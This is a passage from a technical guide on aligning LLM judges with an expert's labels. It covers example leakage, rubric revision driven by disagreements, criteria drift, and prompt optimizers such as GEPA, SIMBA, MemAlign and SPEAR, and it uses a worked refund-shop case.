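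This is why the shop set aside its pool of 40 before running any judge. The team can add pool answers to the prompt or remove them as often as it likes, and they never count toward a score. The 100 development answers stay the same, so the team can compare every version of the prompt on the same 20 failures and 80 passes. If a development answer would make an excellent example, the team should look for a similar one in the pool or ask the expert to label a new one.

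When labels are too scarce for a separate pool of examples, a team can leave out one item at a time. Namazov and colleagues worked with ten cases, five on each of two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. For each case, they put the expert's assessments of the other four on the same article in the prompt as examples, so the prompt never included the expert's verdict on the case being judged. The drawback is that each item gets a slightly different prompt, so the score measures a way of building prompts rather than one finished judge.

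Leakage can also happen through near-duplicates. Granqvist and colleagues took their 30 answers from a set of 100 questions, which consisted of 20 originals phrased five ways each, with different molecules filled in. With only 20 originals, some of the 30 questions must be rewordings of others, so some of the ten test questions were probably rewordings of questions in the set that supplied the examples. The paper reports that the examples reduced the judge's disagreements on completeness from seven to five. Its average error figures are consistent with a count over all 30 answers, which would include the ones used as examples.

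Agichtein and colleagues were stricter about keeping prompt examples out of the evaluation. If a query had supplied general examples for the prompt, they excluded it and all its passages. When a method used labels from the query it was grading, they left the passages with those labels out of the score.

A support assistant often gives the same stock answer to different customers, so many of its answers are near-duplicates. Before dividing the 240 answers, the shop should group the near-duplicates and keep each group in one set. If it has already divided them, it can search the pool for close matches to the development and test answers and keep those matches out of the prompt. In live use, an example that closely matches a new answer helps the judge, but a test full of such matches would be a poor measure of how the judge handles an answer of a kind it hasn't seen.

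Suppose the team adds eight examples from the pool, four passes and four failures, including the pair about bank delays. The judge now catches 12 of the 20 failures instead of 8, still with four false alarms. If the only verdicts that changed were on four failures it used to miss, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, since four changes would all be improvements by chance one time in 16. The judge still misses eight failures, and its critiques of those answers are the best place to look for what is missing from the prompt.

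## Revising the judge's instructions by studying disagreements

With eight expert examples in its prompt, the refund judge still disagrees with the policy expert on 12 of the 100 development answers. It passes eight answers that the expert failed and fails four that the expert passed. Someone can read all 12 in an afternoon, and the reasons contain most of what the team needs for its next revision.

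### One round by hand

The team puts the 12 answers in a spreadsheet with both verdicts and both reasons. Snorkel AI recommends also looking at "slices" of the data, such as questions in Spanish or requests to cancel an account, because a weakness that several items share is hard to spot one row at a time. Suppose the refund team sorts its disagreements like this:

| What the answers have in common | Missed failures | False alarms | Cause |
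|---|---|---|---|
| The item was faulty and the return window had closed | 2 | 0 | Unclear criterion |
| The customer paid partly with a gift card | 2 | 0 | Missing fact |
| On a second look, the expert's label seems wrong | 1 | 1 | Wrong expert label |
| The answer is curt or leaves out something minor | 3 | 3 | Real borderline |

A useful test for the cause of a disagreement is whether a new employee with only the judge's prompt could have reached the expert's verdict. A criterion is unclear if the employee would have had to guess what it meant, and the prompt is missing a fact if they would have had to look something up.

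In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) sorted 2,793 judgments by the kind of criterion involved. Disagreement was 21.5 percent overall, 27.9 percent on criteria that called for critical analysis, and highest, at 36.7 percent, on criteria about quantities. Only 30 judgments involved quantities, and a group that small is only a guide to where to look. Rao and Callison-Burch also caution that a high rate doesn't show that rewriting the criterion would help.

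#### The faulty lamp

In one of the missed failures, a customer writes 41 days after delivery that a lamp has stopped working. The assistant replies that the 30-day return window has closed, so the shop can't refund the order. The judge passes the reply because 41 is more than 30 and the tone is polite. The expert fails it because the 30-day window is for customers who change their mind, while the shop deals with faults for a year.

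The judge's arithmetic is right, but the rubric never explains what the window is for:

> **Before:** Fail an answer that applies the 30-day return window incorrectly.

> **After:** The 30-day return window is for customers who change their mind. If the customer reports a problem with the item, fail an answer that refuses a refund because the window has closed.

The team then reruns the judge on all 100 development answers, including the 88 on which judge and expert already agreed. The judge now fails both answers about faulty items, but it also fails three good ones, which the team would have missed if it had rerun only the two faulty-item answers. In one of the three, a customer had complained on day 50 that a rug was darker than expected, and the assistant rightly refused a refund. The judge failed that answer because it counted the colour as "a problem with the item".

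So the team replaces "reports a problem with the item" with "says the item is broken, damaged or doesn't work", and adds that a customer who dislikes the colour or size has changed their mind. Two of the new false alarms disappear, but one remains, about a chair that "wobbles a bit".

An edit to the prompt can also change the judge's verdicts too little. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and left the answers unchanged. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in 16.8 percent of the pairs and Llama in 32.2 percent. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty despite a manual check, because a small model, Mistral 7B, wrote them. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a judge follows a new sentence just because it is in the prompt.

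Sometimes the judge reasons correctly but gives the wrong verdict. Han and Kim found a case of this while testing a criterion that a response meets only if it *doesn't* ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting entirely of such questions should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. It would be better to rephrase the criterion so that "true" and "false" are harder to confuse, or to ask for "pass" or "fail" instead, since explaining the rule further is unlikely to fix this error.

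#### The gift card

Another customer returns a $60 order, and the assistant promises to refund $60 to their card. The judge passes the answer because the amount matches the order. The expert fails it because the customer paid $20 of it with a gift card. That $20 comes back as store credit, so the card will receive only $40.

The expert's screen showed how the customer had paid, but the judge's prompt gave only the total and the main payment method. No rewording of the rubric alone could have fixed this, so the team changes what goes into the order slot and adds a rule for using it:

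> **Before:** Order: $60, paid by card. The answer must give the correct refund amount.

> **After:** The customer paid $40 of the order by card and $20 by gift card. The answer must give the correct amount for each payment method. Gift-card money comes back as store credit.

The new fact and the new rule count as one change because neither is much use alone. The judge now catches this failure but still misses the other gift-card answer, which tells the customer that the money will come back "the same way you paid". The team leaves that one for the next round.

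The team makes the lamp and gift-card edits in separate runs so it can tell which one caused the false alarms. Extra runs are cheap. Han and Kim paid $237 for about 130,000 judge requests at bulk prices, or 18 cents per hundred, though a prompt with eight long examples would cost more.

#### Wrong labels and borderline answers

The expert rereads the two answers with doubtful labels and changes both, one from fail to pass and the other from pass to fail. Such mistakes are normal. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, people labelled more than 10,000 items, and an expert later reviewed a set chosen for its disagreements with an LLM. In several cases the LLM had been right. For example, the human annotators had overlooked that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker. (SPEAR, a program that revises prompts, has also turned up contradictory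 labels.)

Corrected labels raise agreement without improving the judge, so the team has to score the old prompt again before it compares versions:

| | Failures caught | False alarms | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, original labels | 12 of 20 | 4 | 88% |
| Old prompt, corrected labels | 13 of 20 | 3 | 90% |
| New prompt, corrected labels | 16 of 20 | 4 | 92% |

Half of the apparent gain of four points came from the labels.

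The team leaves the six borderline answers as they are. It could write a rule for each, but a sentence that corrects the judge on one curt answer may well make it wrong on another, and may cause errors that the development set doesn't reveal. The team has no rule to add until the expert can say what separates the curt answers that pass from the ones that fail.

### A published example

*How to Align an LLM as a Judge*, a guide from the makers of the Ragas evaluation toolkit, documents a round of prompt revision from October 2025. The data were 160 answers to business questions, each with an expert's pass or fail label and shorthand notes on what a good answer should contain. The first prompt instructed GPT-4o mini only to check whether the answer contained the points in the notes. The model agreed with the expert on 75.6 percent of answers, and in all 39 disagreements it passed an answer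 that the expert had failed.

The guide describes four patterns in these disagreements. The judge passed answers that lacked one or two points, accepted points that were only implied, misread abbreviations such as "post-$" for post-money valuation, and ignored symbols that marked essential points. The new prompt explains the abbreviations and tells the judge to check each point in turn and fail any answer that lacks one. Agreement between the judge and the expert rose to 86.9 percent.

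The diagnosis is useful, but the evidence for the new prompt is weak. The guide tests it on the same 160 answers used to revise the old one. The guide also makes all the changes at once, and doesn't report whether the judge was still too lenient in all 21 remaining disagreements. The new prompt tells the judge to accept clearly implied points, though accepting implied points was one of the original complaints about the judge. In one sample disagreement, the guide says that the answer covers all the points and that the annotators failed it for "subtle omissions". The label could be wrong or the case could be borderline, but the guide counts it as the judge's error.

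### Honeycomb's three rounds

The best-known case of manual revision is Husain's earlier work with Honeycomb, which he described in 2024. After three rounds of revision using expert Phillip Carter's spreadsheet, the judge agreed with him on more than 90 percent of queries. Husain explains on hamel.dev that he used raw agreement because about half of the queries were failures. With that balance, 90 percent agreement means a kappa of about 0.8, compared with about 0.69 on the refund data.

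He doesn't report testing the judge on queries that weren't used to revise the prompt. Carter had also learned from the judge's critiques that he was inconsistent on edge cases, so part of the final agreement may have come from changes in his own judgments rather than in the prompt.

Husain has also seen the process fail. The product may try to do too much, or the team may work without the right expert, skip the written critiques, or expect more agreement than is feasible. When that happens, he tries to fix the underlying problem, and sometimes has to rely more on human labels.

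### Criteria drift

Carter's experience fits what Shankar and colleagues had found in their study of EvalGen, where they coined the term "criteria drift." They recruited nine practitioners who had built LLM products and asked them to evaluate GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to identify up to three well-known people or things and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for the outputs, and they thought aloud and graded outputs as good or bad while they worked.

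Five of the nine participants wanted new criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

Participants also meant different things by the same criterion. They all wanted tweets without hashtags, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted Nike left out and another only wanted the "#" removed. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for "#" and so matched only the second person's grades. A third participant, who was unsure about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

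Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8, mainly because participants were still unsure of their own criteria.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would stop changing with more time, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new kinds of output. But their participants were developers who had 40 minutes for a task that most of them hadn't chosen. Someone who has handled refund disputes for years would probably start with firmer standards.

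In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts in nutrition and maths teaching to write criteria for questions from their own fields, first after reading only the prompt and again after reading an LLM's output. The experts wrote many of their criteria from the prompt alone, which suggests that expertise helps, but their criteria still drifted after they read the output.

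The study also compared the experts with lay users and five LLMs. After seeing outputs, all three groups wrote criteria about features explicitly present in them. Szymanski and colleagues worry that criteria written this way, especially by LLMs, may overfit to flawed outputs. At the shop, if the assistant never tells customers with faulty goods about the repair service, the expert may stop expecting it to. To guard against this, the expert could pick a few questions and note what a good reply to each should contain before reading the assistant's answers.

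### When the expert's standard changes

Suppose the policy expert reads several refusals and decides that the assistant must always tell the customer how to appeal. Last week, the expert passed some refusals that didn't do this. If those labels stay, the label set will follow two conflicting standards, and the team may spend a round revising the prompt to fix a contradiction that no prompt can resolve.

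One of the EvalGen participants dealt with this badly. Twice, this person gave an output a bad grade without thinking it was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. It is better to change the earlier grades, as teachers do when they revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays. For the shop, this means:

1. Write down the new rule and the date.
2. Find every refusal among the 240 answers, including those in the example pool and the test set.
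3. Have the expert relabel them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and keep the old labels on file.
4. Score the current and previous prompts again on the new development labels.

The team still shouldn't read the relabelled test answers for ideas.

#### A new standard or just noise

One changed label doesn't prove that an expert's standard has changed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. They weren't told that one human-written idea appeared both times. Their overall ratings of that idea had a reliability of only 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. A researcher's rating had to move by about 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 before the change clearly exceeded the noise.

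The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, and researchers gave qualities such as originality and clarity about the same importance throughout. So despite the paper's title, much of the "drift" may be inconsistency rather than a new standard. Refund answers should be easier to rate than research ideas, but the distinction still matters. The expert's standard has changed if they can state a new rule and apply it to other answers, but if they just feel differently about one answer today, that answer is probably borderline.

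#### Drifting toward the judge

A more serious problem arises when an expert changes a label because the judge's critique was persuasive. Sometimes the expert should change it, because a judge's justification can reveal a blind spot in the expert's reasoning, as Snorkel AI notes. But the expert may also be giving in, and it is hard for the expert to tell the difference. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident in their answers but did no better on simple checks of understanding.

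Asking a second expert doesn't help if both have seen the judge's verdict. When GPT-4's labels were already highlighted on the form, all five workers agreed on 38 percent of them, compared with 8 percent when people worked unaided.

The usual way of correcting labels makes this hard to detect. If the expert rereads only the answers on which they disagree with the judge, every changed pass-or-fail label moves toward the judge, so agreement can't fall. Suppose the expert changes 8 percent of labels on a second reading for no particular reason. Rereading the 12 disagreements would then add about one agreement, while rereading the other 88 answers, which the usual method skips, would remove about seven.

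The team can avoid this by mixing the 12 answers with, say, 24 on which judge and expert agreed, and having the expert relabel all 36 without seeing any verdicts. The expert reads the judge's critiques only afterwards. If the expert then changes a label, they should give a reason based on the refund policy or on what happens to customers, rather than just saying that the judge makes a good point. A colleague who hasn't seen the critique can then label the same answer.

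### Which rubric edits help

A team that has found an unclear criterion still has to decide how to rewrite it. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared several kinds of edits to the judge's rubric, using existing human scores and changing nothing else. They had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, score essays on criteria such as content and word choice, and answer yes-or-no questions about whether an AI's output had followed each part of an instruction.

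The judges graded all the criteria in one request, then each criterion in a separate request, and then each one separately with three scored examples and extra context. Here are some of the results, as Kendall correlations with the human scores:

| | Judge | One request | Separate requests | Separate, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice, essay task 1 | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
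| | Llama | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Content, essay task 6 | GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| | Llama | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Llama | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

For GPT-4o, the version with examples and context was the best on all 13 essay criteria, though some of the gains were tiny. For Llama, separate requests did most of the work. They significantly improved agreement on 11 of the 13 criteria, but adding examples and context then significantly lowered it on three. GPT-4o's results with separate requests were mixed, with significant gains on six criteria and losses on four. A team that switches its judge to another model therefore can't assume that its old edits still help. (Examples and context arrived together, so the study can't tell which of them made the difference.)

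Separate requests helped most with the instruction questions. When a judge answered them all at once, it leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which an early impression of the output affects every later answer.

Splitting a judgment into parts doesn't always help, though. With the original rubrics, GPT-4o's single overall score for following instructions had a correlation of 0.54 with people's overall scores, while the sum of its separate yes-or-no answers had a correlation of only 0.46 with the sum of people's answers. Huynh and colleagues point out that a simple count gives every part equal weight. If the shop later divides its rubric into timing, amount and tone, a simple count would wrongly treat an answer that promises the wrong date as two-thirds acceptable when its amount and tone are fine. The shop should therefore check that its way of combining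 the three verdicts reproduces the expert's overall verdict.

They also cut the number of examples in the overall essay rubrics from 10–18 to three. GPT-4o's agreement fell on the two essay tasks whose original examples included explanations and rose on the one whose examples had only scores. Three tasks provide only weak evidence for keeping the expert's reasons in the prompt.

### Clarifying a rubric without the expert

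Expert time is the scarcest resource in this process, and it could be saved by having several LLM judges find the unclear clauses and another model rewrite them. Han and Kim tested this approach, fixing their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance.

The researchers split the rubrics of three public datasets into 75 smaller criteria, and five judges graded a development sample on each one. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote, once each, the 23 criteria on which the judges disagreed most. The researchers gave it the disputed items and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. As a control, it also rewrote 23 criteria that the procedure hadn't selected. The five judges then graded new items with each version of the rubric.

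| Dataset | Human reference | Change in agreement among judges (alpha) | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, news summaries | Mean of three experts | +0.069 | −0.007 (Kendall correlation) |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | Majority of physicians | −0.012 | −0.023 (macro F1) |
| USR, general dialogue | Mean of three annotators | +0.027 | +0.005 (Spearman correlation) |

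Only the gain in agreement among judges on SummEval met the study's criteria for an effect. Alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the control criteria made almost no difference, so the procedure found clauses that the judges were interpreting differently. Agreement with the experts did not change detectably (95 percent interval, −0.037 to 0.021), so any benefit was probably small. The decline on HealthBench was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

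On all three datasets, judges agreed slightly better with people when using the control rubrics than when using the targeted ones. The differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that making judges agree with each other brings them closer to people.

Han and Kim's explanation is that a model without human labels can't know which of several readings the experts had in mind. For example, the refund policy might say "refunds take five business days", and five judges might disagree on whether that includes the bank's delay. An editor could remove the ambiguity by writing that the customer will have the money within five business days. But if the expert's reading excludes the bank's delay, all five judges would then agree on passing answers that the expert fails.

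The study is limited because the editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, and each criterion got only one rewrite. On HealthBench, the edited criteria applied to just 15 percent of the test items. Still, the result fits He and colleagues' work on tutoring remarks, where experts' explanations of disputed items substantially improved the rules. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among judges to find ambiguous clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to resolve them.

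Mukherjee and colleagues show how far agreement among judges can be from agreement with people. Five LLMs and three people graded 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. These are the average correlations between pairs of graders:

| What they graded | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
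| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two rows, judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. The judges seem to have shared a standard that differed from the human one. Averaging more judges didn't fix this, because the average moved closer to what the judges had in common. Most of the gap in agreement disappeared on checkable requirements.

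For the refund shop, a panel of judges might therefore be fairly good at checking whether an answer states the right amount, if the prompt includes the payment record. But if all five judges approve of an apology that the policy expert finds cold, their agreement is only weak evidence that the expert is wrong. The panel could still save the expert some time by grading a few hundred unlabelled answers and picking out the ones the judges disagree on, for the expert to label next.

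## Letting software revise the prompt

In the last round, someone read the refund judge's mistakes, worked out what had caused them, rewrote a sentence of the prompt and ran the judge on the development set again. A prompt optimizer is software that uses a language model to do this work instead. It proposes new versions of the judge's prompt, tests each one against the expert's labels and keeps the versions that bring the judge's verdicts closest to those labels.

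### The task in symbols

Call the prompt $P$, the items $x_1,\ldots,x_N$ and the expert's labels $y_1,\ldots,y_N$. With prompt $P$, the judge gives item $x_i$ the label $J(P,x_i)$. The optimizer looks for

$$P^* = \arg\max_{P}\; A\big(J(P,x_1),\ldots,J(P,x_N);\;y_1,\ldots,y_N\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{judge calls}\le B$$

where $A$ is a measure of agreement, such as kappa, and $B$ is the budget. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, define the task in nearly these terms. No formula predicts how a changed sentence will affect the verdicts, so the software has to try prompts out, and every trial uses up some of the budget. One pass over the refund development set takes 100 calls, so 500 calls allow only five full passes.

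An optimizer raises whatever $A$ measures, so a poor choice of $A$ can make the judge worse. Lu and colleagues saw this with TextGrad, an optimizer in which a model criticises the outputs and then edits the prompt to address the criticism. TextGrad scored its prompts by accuracy on a set where 78 percent of the items had the same label. For a judge of job locations, it reached about 87 percent on this measure, but kappa with the human labels was −0.06, slightly lower than before optimization.

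Raw agreement would be just as risky for the refund judge, because a judge that passes everything scores 80 percent. Kappa avoids this, but it can only be computed over a whole set, and some optimizers need a score for each item. One fix is to give 4 points for a correct verdict on a failure and 1 point for a correct verdict on a pass. With 20 failures and 80 passes, each group is then worth 80 points, and the total is proportional to balanced accuracy.

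The software also needs some labelled items whose errors it can read and others for choosing between prompts. The refund team could split its development set in half, with ten failures in each part, and keep the test set out of the search. With only ten failures, changing the verdict on one of them moves sensitivity by ten percentage points, so an optimizer that tries dozens of prompts will sometimes pick one that was just lucky.

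### GEPA

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) improves a prompt by having a model reflect on its errors. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems with several prompts. For a judge with only one, it works like this:

1. Score the starting prompt on every item in the selection set, and put it in a pool of candidates.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool.
3. Run the judge with that prompt on a few items from the other set. Collect its reasoning, its scores and any written feedback.
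4. Give all of this to a second model, usually a stronger one, which diagnoses the mistakes and writes a new version of the prompt.
5. Run the new version on the same few items. If it does better, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

Step 2 is unusual. A search that only improves the best prompt so far can get stuck, so GEPA also keeps prompts that are strong on particular items. Suppose the selection set has five answers. Prompt A gets answers 1 to 4 right, prompt B gets 1, 2 and 5, and prompt C gets only 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every answer and better on some. It then chooses between A and B in proportion to the number of answers on which each is among the best, so it picks A with probability 4/7 and B with probability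 3/7. B is worse overall, but no other prompt gets answer 5 right. If answer 5 is about a gift card, B may well contain a gift-card rule that A lacks.

GEPA can use the expert's justifications directly, since the feedback in step 3 can be any text. DSPy, an open-source framework for building and tuning LLM programs, includes GEPA. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* recommends returning written feedback with every score. A score alone would give the reflecting model much less information.

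Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on tasks such as maths problems and multi-step questions, where it beat reinforcement learning and DSPy's older optimizer, MIPROv2. Those tasks are quite different from matching an expert's judgment. Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, report results for a judge at Dropbox that rates a document's relevance to a search from 1 to 5. People had rated the same documents and briefly explained their ratings. For each disagreement, the reflecting model received both ratings, the size and direction of the gap, and both explanations.

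With GEPA's prompt, the judge's squared error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 8.83 to 4.86. (If 100 stands for the largest possible gap of four points, the typical error fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9.) The comparison favored GEPA, because people had tuned the old prompt for OpenAI's o3 and Dropbox was moving the judge to a cheaper model. But the goal was to move the judge, and with GEPA that took one or two days instead of one or two weeks of editing by hand.

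Some of GEPA's early prompts had flaws that the score didn't reveal. They contained keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the training examples, which helped on those examples but not on others. Some also changed the rating scale to 1–3 or 1–4. Wang and Meyerzon added instructions that forbade both. Anyone who uses GEPA should read the whole prompt it returns before deploying it.

The team was more cautious with the o3 judge, because several other systems already depended on it. People explained its large errors, and the team condensed the explanations into one-line instructions. One instruction is to lower the rating of documents over a year old by at least a point, unless they are "clearly evergreen". The optimizer could only choose which lines to include. This limits the search, but a person can check every line beforehand.

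### SIMBA

SIMBA, another DSPy optimizer, looks for items on which the judge is inconsistent. DSPy expands the name as Stochastic Introspective Mini-Batch Ascent. (MLflow's *SIMBA Alignment Optimizer* expands it as Simplified Multi-Bootstrap Aggregation, but it is the same software.) The steps are roughly these:

1. Draw a random batch of labelled items, 32 by default.
2. Run the judge on them repeatedly, and find the items it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.
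3. For such an item, either have a model write a rule based on its own successes and failures, or add a successful run to the prompt as an example.
4. Test the new candidates on further batches, keep the good ones and repeat, for eight rounds by default.

Suppose the expert passed the answer about the chair that "wobbles a bit", but the refund judge passes it on some runs and fails it on others. The judge's reasoning in the passing and failing runs should differ where the prompt is vague. DeepEval's *SIMBA*, a guide to another implementation, explains that an item the judge always gets right or always gets wrong provides little information.

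That is a limitation for a team with an expert. If the refund judge's prompt never states how the customer paid, the judge will probably get a gift-card answer wrong every time, and SIMBA would have no successful run to compare. The examples SIMBA adds also contain the judge's reasoning instead of the expert's, and that reasoning may be wrong, because a run counts as successful if its label is right.

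MLflow's command for aligning a judge with human labels uses SIMBA by default. Microsoft's *Align judges with humans* says that alignment improves agreement by 30 to 50 percent over the original judge. Not every judge can improve that much. The first refund prompt already agreed with the expert on 84 percent of answers, so a 30 percent increase would bring it to 109 percent.

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compared GEPA, SIMBA and three simpler methods, alone and in combination. LLM judges rated chatbot conversations from an online shop for bias, toxicity and personalization, and the software revised the judges' prompts repeatedly as human ratings came in. One of the simpler methods has a strong model write twelve new rubrics, tests them and the current rubric on a small batch, and keeps the best.

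With Gemma 4 as the judge, a medium-sized SIMBA search reduced the average error to about 0.5 points on a five-point scale, using 18.7 million tokens. A larger search used 26.3 million and did no better. With GPT-5.4 nano, running SIMBA and then the rubric rewriter gave the lowest error, about 0.48. Only the small and medium versions of rubric rewriting were efficient for both judges, meaning that no other setting both used fewer tokens and had a lower error. Three runs per setting are too few to establish a firm ranking, but the results are a good reason to try rubric rewriting first.

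### MemAlign

MemAlign uses expert comments to add to the judge's prompt, rather than searching for a better prompt by trial and error. When an expert comments on a batch of verdicts, a model distils the comments into general guidelines, such as always preferring certified views to raw tables. The software also stores specific examples, especially ones the judge got wrong. For each new item, it gives the judge all the guidelines and, by default, the five most similar examples. Databricks calls the guidelines "semantic memory" and the examples "episodic memory".

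In the refund case, the expert's comment on the five-day promise might become the guideline "Fail an answer that promises when the money will reach the customer's account." The answer would go into the store and be retrieved when a customer asks when their money will arrive.

Guidelines are easy to inspect and correct. According to MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, the team can print them and use a single command to remove what the judge has learned from outdated feedback. If the policy expert decides that refusals must mention the right to appeal, for example, the team can withdraw last month's comments on refusals without starting again.

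Databricks compared MemAlign with GEPA, SIMBA and MIPROv2 on five kinds of judgment, from the correctness of answers to the safety of health advice. It trained on 50 examples from each dataset and tested on the rest. It used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and ran each experiment three times. The costs and times below are averages over ten datasets with detailed criteria such as humour and cultural awareness.

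| | MemAlign | The DSPy optimizers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of adapting to up to 50 examples | $0.03 | $1–5 |
| Time to adapt | About 40 seconds | 9–85 minutes |
| Accuracy on training examples | Often above 90% | Often stuck in the 70s or 80s |
| Results on new examples | Better on answer correctness, about equal elsewhere | – |
| Extra time per judgment | 0.8–1 second | None |

These figures come from Databricks, which offers the tool on the platform it sells. Databricks ran GEPA on the "light" setting, and a longer search might have done better.

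MemAlign's result on training examples is less impressive than it looks because of possible leakage. MemAlign retrieves stored training examples, so when the judge scores a training item again, the prompt may already contain the expert's verdict on it. Keeping corrected mistakes corrected is useful in practice, but only new items can test whether the judge has learned the expert's standard, and on those MemAlign mostly ties.

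The speed is more valuable than the saving in money, since even $5 is very little compared with the cost of the eleven hours the policy expert might spend on labels. An expert who waits 40 seconds can correct a verdict, see what changes and comment again in the same sitting, which is impossible if each round takes an hour.

#### Reasons or labels

Databricks also tested whether a judge learns more from an expert's written feedback than from labels. It ran MemAlign on a dataset about interpreting technical jargon, using labels alone, feedback alone or both. Feedback had a slight advantage with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as examples were added. Databricks concludes that experts who have time for only a few examples should explain them, and that otherwise labels alone could be enough.

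That is a modest result for a tool designed around written feedback. Databricks argues that one comment can state a rule that may otherwise take dozens of contrasting examples to convey. Enough labels would eventually convey the same rule, which may be why the advantage shrinks.

Results from one dataset and one small model can't settle whether the reasons help. The Dropbox judge learned from ratings and reasons together, as did the LLMs in He and colleagues' study of tutoring remarks, so neither result isolates the effect of the reasons. The refund expert writes reasons anyway, so giving them to the optimizer takes almost no extra work.

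#### Genie Code's nine judges

In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues tried MemAlign on a harder problem. Genie Code is a Databricks assistant that writes whole data-science notebooks. Nine LLM judges each score one aspect of a notebook from 1 (bad) to 3 (good). Experts scored 50 notebooks with the same rubrics and wrote short justifications. The judges' scores were close to the experts' on several aspects but far too high on others.

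The team divided the notebooks into four groups and scored each group with a judge that MemAlign had adapted to the other three, so no judge saw the expert's verdict on a notebook it was scoring. Adapting one judge took about 25 seconds per group. These are the average gaps between judge and expert on the four aspects that started out worst:

| Aspect | Before MemAlign | After MemAlign | Change in error |
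|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.68 | 0.18 | −74% |
| Use of the trained model | 0.56 | 0.13 | −78% |
| Handling of missing data | 0.47 | 0.05 | −89% |
| Data exploration | 0.41 | 0.54 | +32% |

Databricks advertises that disagreement fell by 74 to 89 percent on the three worst aspects. That is a large improvement on notebooks the judges hadn't seen, but the samples are small. Not every notebook has missing data, and if all scores are whole numbers, the averages of 0.474 and 0.053 can only come from 19 or 38 notebooks. The 89 percent would then be a fall in total disagreement from 9 points to 1, or from 18 to 2. Nosov and colleagues also calculated their confidence intervals by drawing 100 notebooks at a time from the 50, which makes the intervals about 30 percent too narrow.

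The increase on data exploration could be due to chance. Nosov and colleagues point out that the experts disagreed with each other most on this aspect, so MemAlign had no consistent standard to learn.

The stored examples helped, although the researchers had also expected them to do harm, because with only 50 notebooks the "most similar" one might not be similar at all. With guidelines alone, the improvement on missing data disappeared, and the error on experiment logging rose from an acceptable 0.06 to 0.40. Evidently, a guideline drawn from a few comments can be too broad, and the examples show the judge where it stops applying. Data exploration was again the exception, and the judge may have scored it better without its disputed examples.

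### SPEAR

GEPA and SIMBA follow a fixed routine. SPEAR, from LinkedIn, is an agent, which means a model decides at each step what to do next. It has four tools, which let it run the judge on the labelled data, run Python code on the results, replace the prompt, or stop. With Python it can count errors by category or group them by a feature of the items that nobody had thought of in advance.

Two safeguards limit the damage from a bad revision. If a full validation run shows less agreement than the best so far, the software restores the best prompt. A team can also set a minimum for a second measure, such as precision. The agent may read the training items in full, but only the labels and verdicts for the validation items.

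Lu and colleagues compared SPEAR with GEPA and TextGrad on judges for LinkedIn's hiring assistant, which turns a recruiter's description of a job into structured fields. GPT-4o was the judge, and each method had seven independent runs. These are the mean kappas with human labels:

| What the judge checks | SPEAR | GEPA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job location | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Employment type | 0.56 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
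| Unsound inferences | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

SPEAR leads on all three, but only its lead over GEPA on job location is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The comparison also wasn't quite even, because SPEAR optimized for kappa, the measure in the table, while GEPA and TextGrad optimized for accuracy, and TextGrad used a weaker model to write its edits. The scores come from the same validation items that guided the search, and on a held-out part of those items SPEAR scored well below GEPA on employment type.

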